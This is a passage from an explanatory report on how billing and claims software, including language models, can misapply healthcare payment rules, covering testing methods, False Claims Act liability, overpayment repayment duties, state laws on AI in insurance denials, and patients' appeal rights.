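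The argument for testing both sides of an exception is less direct. In the test by Simpson and colleagues, the prompt that reduced wrong refusals also produced many false acceptances. A tester who reran only the wrongly refused cases would have concluded that the new prompt was better. This is a reason to also test cases that should be refused, although Simpson and colleagues did not measure how many wrong payments such testing prevents.

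Date tests are mostly sound engineering. One test claim with a nurse's visit on the third day after discharge could have exposed the miscount in Medicare's edit. But a date test works only if the correct result depends on the date. Hölter and colleagues included claims from the last day of their old catalogue and the first day of the new one. The two versions differ only in the limit on blood samples, which rises from two to three, and none of those claims includes more than one sample. A program that switched versions a day early would therefore have reached the same decisions. Claims for three blood samples on each date would reveal the error, because the program should reject the claim for 31 December and allow the one for 1 January. For a Medicare grouper, a tester could use a stay in one of the 18 deleted DRGs, with discharge on 30 September and then on 1 October.

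Running past claims through both the old and new software is also sound engineering, though the argument for it here rests on past failures rather than a measured benefit. A tester checks whether a new rule explains each changed result. If CMS had done this before its October 2020 update, the results should have shown that the check on early discharges no longer worked.

However, a difference between the two versions doesn't show which one is wrong, since the old one may have been at fault, as in North Carolina. Comparing them also can't reveal a mistake they share, so it is a poor substitute for testing on cases with known answers.

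Testers also need to repeat these checks on a language model after release, because its accuracy can change without notice, as it did in the test by Simpson and colleagues.

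## Who is responsible when software misreads a payment rule?

Some wrong claims will get through however well a company tests its software. US law holds people and companies responsible for these claims, and how much they owe depends largely on what they knew. A clinic that overbilled Medicare by honest mistake has to return the money. If it knew the claims were false, it can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

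The larger liabilities arise under the False Claims Act, which protects federal money, including Medicare and Medicaid payments. A private insurer that pays a wrong bill with its own money usually has to rely on its contract with the provider or on state law.

### What counts as a knowing false claim

Under the U.S. Code's *False claims* section, the Act covers anyone who "knowingly presents, or causes to be presented" a false claim. "Knowingly" includes three states of mind. The table applies the Supreme Court's explanation of each to the knee injection that software wrongly coded as ultrasound-guided.

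| State of mind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Being aware that the claim is false | The biller has read the note and knows the doctor did not guide the needle |
| Deliberate ignorance | Being aware of a substantial risk that the claim is false and avoiding finding out | A manager hears that the software overcodes injections and tells staff not to look into it |
| Reckless disregard | Being conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and sending the claim anyway | A manager has seen several wrong codes but keeps sending the software's claims unchecked |

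Under the U.S. Code (2010), the government does not have to prove that anyone intended to defraud it. But the federal appeals court ruling in *USA. v. C.W. Roen Construction* (9th Cir. 1999) repeats that negligence and innocent mistakes do not make a company liable.

Many payment rules are unclear. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023) held that a company can still "know" a claim is false under such a rule, rejecting companies' earlier argument that nobody could. Whistleblowers had accused two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway, of overcharging Medicare and Medicaid, which often limit payment to a pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. According to their evidence, Safeway charged $10 in 94 percent of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of a cholesterol drug, but reported prices as high as $108.

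A lower court had ruled for the chains, regardless of what they themselves believed, because a reasonable person could have taken the phrase to mean the full retail price. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the chains' own beliefs mattered. Its opinion, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023), gives the example of a driver who passes a sign reading "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". The sign is vague, but the driver can't use that as an excuse if a police officer has told them that anything over 50 miles an hour is unreasonable.

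Responsibility depends on what a company believed when it sent the claim, so its lawyers can't excuse the claim later with a reading that nobody there had in mind. But an honest misreading "might have been a forgivable mistake".

In March 2025, a jury found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims but was not liable because the claims had caused the government no damage, as Arnold & Porter's *No Cause for Concern* (2025) recounts. A judge refused the whistleblowers a new trial that November, according to Bloomberg Law's *SuperValu Stops Whistleblowers’ Bid for New Trial in Fraud Case* (2025).

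The ruling has also affected disputes over other unclear rules. Four days later, the U.S. Department of Justice cited it against the insurer Cigna, which had argued that parts of the ICD coding guidelines were ambiguous. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a later case about a drug manufacturer that had asked CMS to change a pricing rule. CMS refused and issued guidance that allegedly contradicted the company's reading of the rule, but the company allegedly kept following its own reading. A federal appeals court allowed the lawsuit to continue because these events could show that the company knew of the risk.

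### If a biller follows a language model's answer

Suppose a biller asks a language model whether an ultrasound examination and a knee injection at the same visit justify the code for a guided injection. The model wrongly answers yes, and she bills Medicare for a guided injection. The Supreme Court has not ruled on a case like this, so predicting the likely results requires both settled law and inference.

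| What the biller knew | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| She believed the answer and had no reason to doubt it | No knowing false claim, but the clinic must repay Medicare once it learns of the error | The protection for honest mistakes is settled; that it covers trust in a model is an inference |
| She had read a notice from Medicare's contractor that contradicted the answer, and understood it | She and the clinic could be liable, even if the rule is unclear | Follows closely from SuperValu |
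| She knew the model often misread this kind of rule, but did not check | Possibly reckless disregard or deliberate ignorance | Inference; depends on how serious the known risk was |
| The risk was obvious, but it never occurred to her | Uncertain | The Supreme Court expressly left this open |

The third case is likely to cause the most argument. Everyone who uses these models knows that they are sometimes wrong, but so are human coders, and billing from a coder's work is not reckless in itself. Knowing that a tool makes some errors is therefore probably not enough to make a clinic reckless. That changes if the clinic's own audit finds that the tool gets a quarter of guided injections wrong and the clinic keeps using it without checking its output.

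Clinics have legal reasons to test their software. A manager who suspects a fault and cancels the audit to avoid confirming it fits the definition of deliberate ignorance. A clinic that checks can also more easily prove an honest belief, especially if it keeps a record of the rule it consulted, the model's answer and the reviewer's reasons.

None of this helps a company that deliberately sets its software to overbill, as the government alleged Vohra did. Physicians Practice's *Recent False Claims Act settlement highlights emerging area of risk* (2025) quotes a Justice Department official's warning to providers that manipulate their record systems.

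### The duty to repay after finding a fault

A clinic can't keep money from a false claim once it finds out, even if nobody knew the claim was false when the clinic sent it. The current regulation, eCFR's *Requirements for reporting and returning of overpayments*, generally gives a provider 60 days after identifying an overpayment to report and return it. The duty covers overpayments identified within six years of being received. A provider that knowingly keeps the money past the deadline can become liable under the False Claims Act, even if the original claim was an honest mistake.

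Two parts of the rule changed in 2025, as Bass, Berry & Sims' *A New Year a New Overpayment Rule* explains. Previously, the duty could also cover overpayments that a provider should have found through "reasonable diligence". Now a provider has identified an overpayment only if it knows about the overpayment, deliberately avoids knowing or recklessly disregards it. The rule is probably now easier on a clinic that was merely careless.

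The other change concerns how long a provider has to look for related errors, which is especially important after a software fault. Suppose a clinic billed 400 injections with the faulty program from the second section. On 1 March, its manager confirms that one of them was not guided and sees that the software chose the code. The other 399 may be wrong for the same reason. If the clinic promptly investigates in good faith, the deadline is suspended until it has calculated the total or until 28 August, 180 days after the discovery, whichever comes first.

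If all 400 codes are wrong, the clinic owes Medicare $12,800. Someone has to read the notes to see which injections the doctor guided, but the regulation allows the clinic to estimate the total from a statistical sample if it describes its method.

A large hospital system may have far more records to read. Ropes & Gray's *CMS Issues Final Rules for Medicare Parts A and B Overpayments* (2024) argues that 180 days may be too short for such a system to finish its investigation and points out that the rule does not explain what to do in that case. The old rule arguably gave providers more flexibility, because they had not "identified" an overpayment until they had calculated its amount.

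The manager might instead learn of the fault from the software supplier. A general notice that some injection codes are wrong may not identify any particular overpayment. But a clinic that received the notice and chose not to search its claims would have trouble arguing that it did not know about the overpayments. The regulation does not mention software, so this is an inference from its definition of "knowingly".

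In May 2026, Oglethorpe, which operates psychiatric hospitals, and three of its leaders agreed to pay $32 million. According to Gibson Dunn, the government alleged that the company had kept Medicare payments that its own consultants had identified as overpayments.

Tools that search charts for missed diagnoses can create the same problem, because they also find codes that the chart does not support. In March 2026, the insurer Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million over its Medicare Advantage diagnoses. The government alleged that Aetna used chart reviews to add diagnoses but did not withdraw those that the same reviews showed were unsupported.

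The 60-day rule covers only the money owed to Medicare, so the clinic has to refund the patients' shares separately.

### When a software company can be liable

A software company does not usually send claims to Medicare, but it can be liable for causing a customer to send false ones, even if the customer is not guilty. In *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), the Supreme Court treated it as settled that the government can sue a subcontractor that causes a main contractor to submit a false claim. The subcontractor in that case had supplied falsely marked electronic parts.

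The supplier must still have acted knowingly. If the analyst who misread the injection rule made an honest mistake, the supplier is probably not liable under the Act, although its customers might have a claim under their contracts. If customers then reported the error and the supplier kept selling the program unchanged to protect its revenue, the case against it would be much stronger.

Independent Health, an insurer in Buffalo, New York, created a coding company called DxID to search old medical records and question doctors to find diagnoses that would raise the insurer's Medicare Advantage payments. DxID sold the same service to other insurers. The government alleged that from 2011 until at least 2017, Independent Health submitted diagnoses that the records did not support, with help from DxID and its chief executive, Betsy Gaffney.

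In December 2024, Independent Health agreed to pay $34.5 million for itself and DxID, and up to $63.5 million more depending on its finances. Gaffney agreed to pay $2 million herself. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Medicare Advantage Provider Independent Health to Pay Up To $98M* states that the claims were only allegations. KFF Health News' *In Settling Fraud Case, New York Medicare Advantage Insurer, CEO Will Pay* reports that neither Independent Health nor Gaffney admitted wrongdoing.

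The settlement shows that the government will pursue a coding company and its chief executive as well as the insurer that submits the codes. But DxID allegedly helped inflate payments on purpose, so the case is weak evidence of how the government would treat a supplier that sells a program with an accidental fault.

Other contractors have settled similar cases. In 2026, two companies that assessed patients for Medicare Advantage insurers, and one company's founder, agreed to pay $56.5 million over allegedly false diagnoses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Matrix, HealthFair and HealthFair Founder Agree to Pay $56.5M*. Briseño (2026), in *Fla. Billing Co. To Settle With Feds Over $15M Medicare Fraud*, reports a settlement with an outside coding and billing business accused of helping a Miami laboratory defraud Medicare.

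### What insurers may leave to software

The False Claims Act is little help to a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay. Other rules, which vary by type of plan, limit how insurers may use software to deny care.

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A doctor or other suitable professional must review any denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. In guidance that February, CMS explained that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need nursing care but may not end coverage on the prediction alone. The nH Predict lawsuits allege conduct close to what this guidance prohibits.

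Most of the new law on private insurance comes from the states. California's SB 1120 took effect in January 2025. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Bipartisan Revolt Against Algorithmic Denials*, it bars insurers from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity unless a licensed physician with relevant expertise has made the decision. The statute also allows another licensed professional to make the decision if they are competent to judge the case.

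Several other states followed. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) summarises the main laws of 2025, and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) covers later ones.

| State | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Arizona | A physician must personally review a claim or request before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary |
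| Nebraska | AI may not be the only basis for finding care unnecessary |
| Maryland | The tool must use the patient's history and circumstances, and the state may inspect it |
| Alabama | The insurer must disclose its use of AI, which may not make the decision alone |
| Indiana | AI may not be the only basis for downcoding a claim on grounds of medical necessity |

Some of the laws passed in 2026 are not yet in force. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) gives the dates. Washington's law took effect on 11 June, Iowa's on 1 July and Alabama's on 1 October. The Colorado, Georgia and Utah laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and a new Illinois law takes effect a year later. Connecticut also announced rules in September for its state employees' health plans (Golvala, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*, 2026).

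Lists of these laws differ. RISE Health's list includes Arizona but not Indiana, while a KFF list from April, reported by Digital Health Insights (2026), includes Indiana but not Arizona. An insurer that relied on only one list could miss a law that applies to it.

The wording of each law also affects how much it protects patients. If a law only bars AI from being the "sole basis" for a denial, an insurer might argue that a doctor's quick signature, like those on Cigna's PxDx denials, is enough to comply. Some laws might not count a code-matching list like PxDx as AI. Maryland's reporting rule avoids that problem by covering any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", according to the American Medical Association's *Issue brief state legislative update AI health care*.

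Most of these laws concern medical necessity, so they may not cover an insurer that accepts the care as necessary but automatically lowers the visit level. Even Indiana's downcoding rule is limited to medical necessity. But Indiana does impose parallel duties on providers that use AI to prepare claims, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

These state laws don't protect many patients. Federal law largely overrides state insurance rules for Medicare Advantage. It also generally exempts employers' self-funded plans from those rules. In these plans, the employer pays the claims and often hires an insurer to process them. Most Americans with insurance through work are in self-funded plans.

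### The federal attempt to override state laws

In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against most state regulation of AI. InsuranceNewsNet's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* quotes the order's argument that "excessive State regulation" holds back American companies. According to PYMNTS, the order proposes suing states with burdensome AI laws or withholding federal funds from them.

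An executive order does not cancel state laws. Congress could override them by statute, or a court could strike one down, but an insurer can't ignore a law merely because the president objects to it. Levy (2026) reports in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that six months after the order, Congress had stalled and states were regulating AI more. According to Horowitz (2026) in *States are writing their own playbook as federal health AI rules*, states were still setting their own rules for AI in health care in early December 2026, while federal policy remained unclear.

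### What a patient can do

A patient who suspects an overcharge can start by asking the provider for an itemised bill with the procedure codes. Patients with traditional Medicare have a legal right to an itemised statement within 30 days of a written request. Federal privacy law also generally gives patients a right to copies of their medical and billing records, normally within 30 days.

The woman with the painful knee could then compare the bill with her medical record. If it has no ultrasound recording of the injection, she can ask the clinic to correct the claim and refund her $8. If the clinic refuses, she can report the charge to Medicare.

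If an insurer has refused to pay, the patient can appeal. The deadlines depend on the coverage.

| Coverage | First appeal | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Most private plans | To the insurer, within 180 days of the denial | By an independent reviewer; under the federal process, the patient has four months to apply after the insurer's final refusal |
| Traditional Medicare | To the contractor, within 120 days | By a separate Medicare contractor |
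| Medicare Advantage | To the plan, within 65 days | By an independent reviewer, which receives the case automatically if the plan upholds its denial |
| Medicare Advantage nursing care that is about to end | To an independent quality organisation, by noon on the day before coverage ends | The first appeal is already independent |

A private insurer must accept the external reviewer's decision. But this review mainly covers disputes involving medical judgement, so a patient may not be able to use it to dispute a miscalculated deductible.

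Before appealing, patients in most private plans can ask for free copies of the documents relevant to the decision, including any internal rule the insurer relied on. A patient like van Terheyden, whose vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover, needs to know the insurer's reason to dispute it.

The patient may never learn that software was involved. Federal rules require insurers to give a reason for a denial, but no general federal rule requires them to disclose that a program made or recommended the decision. Alabama requires insurers to disclose their use of AI. In Maryland, insurers report it to the state's insurance commissioner every quarter, but these reports do not tell a patient how the insurer decided her case. Elsewhere, a patient can ask whether the insurer used software, but the insurer may not have to answer.

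Providers have no general federal duty to disclose that software chose the billing codes, and the standard claim has no field to show it. An overcharged patient and her insurer therefore can't tell from the claim whether a coder or a program made the mistake.
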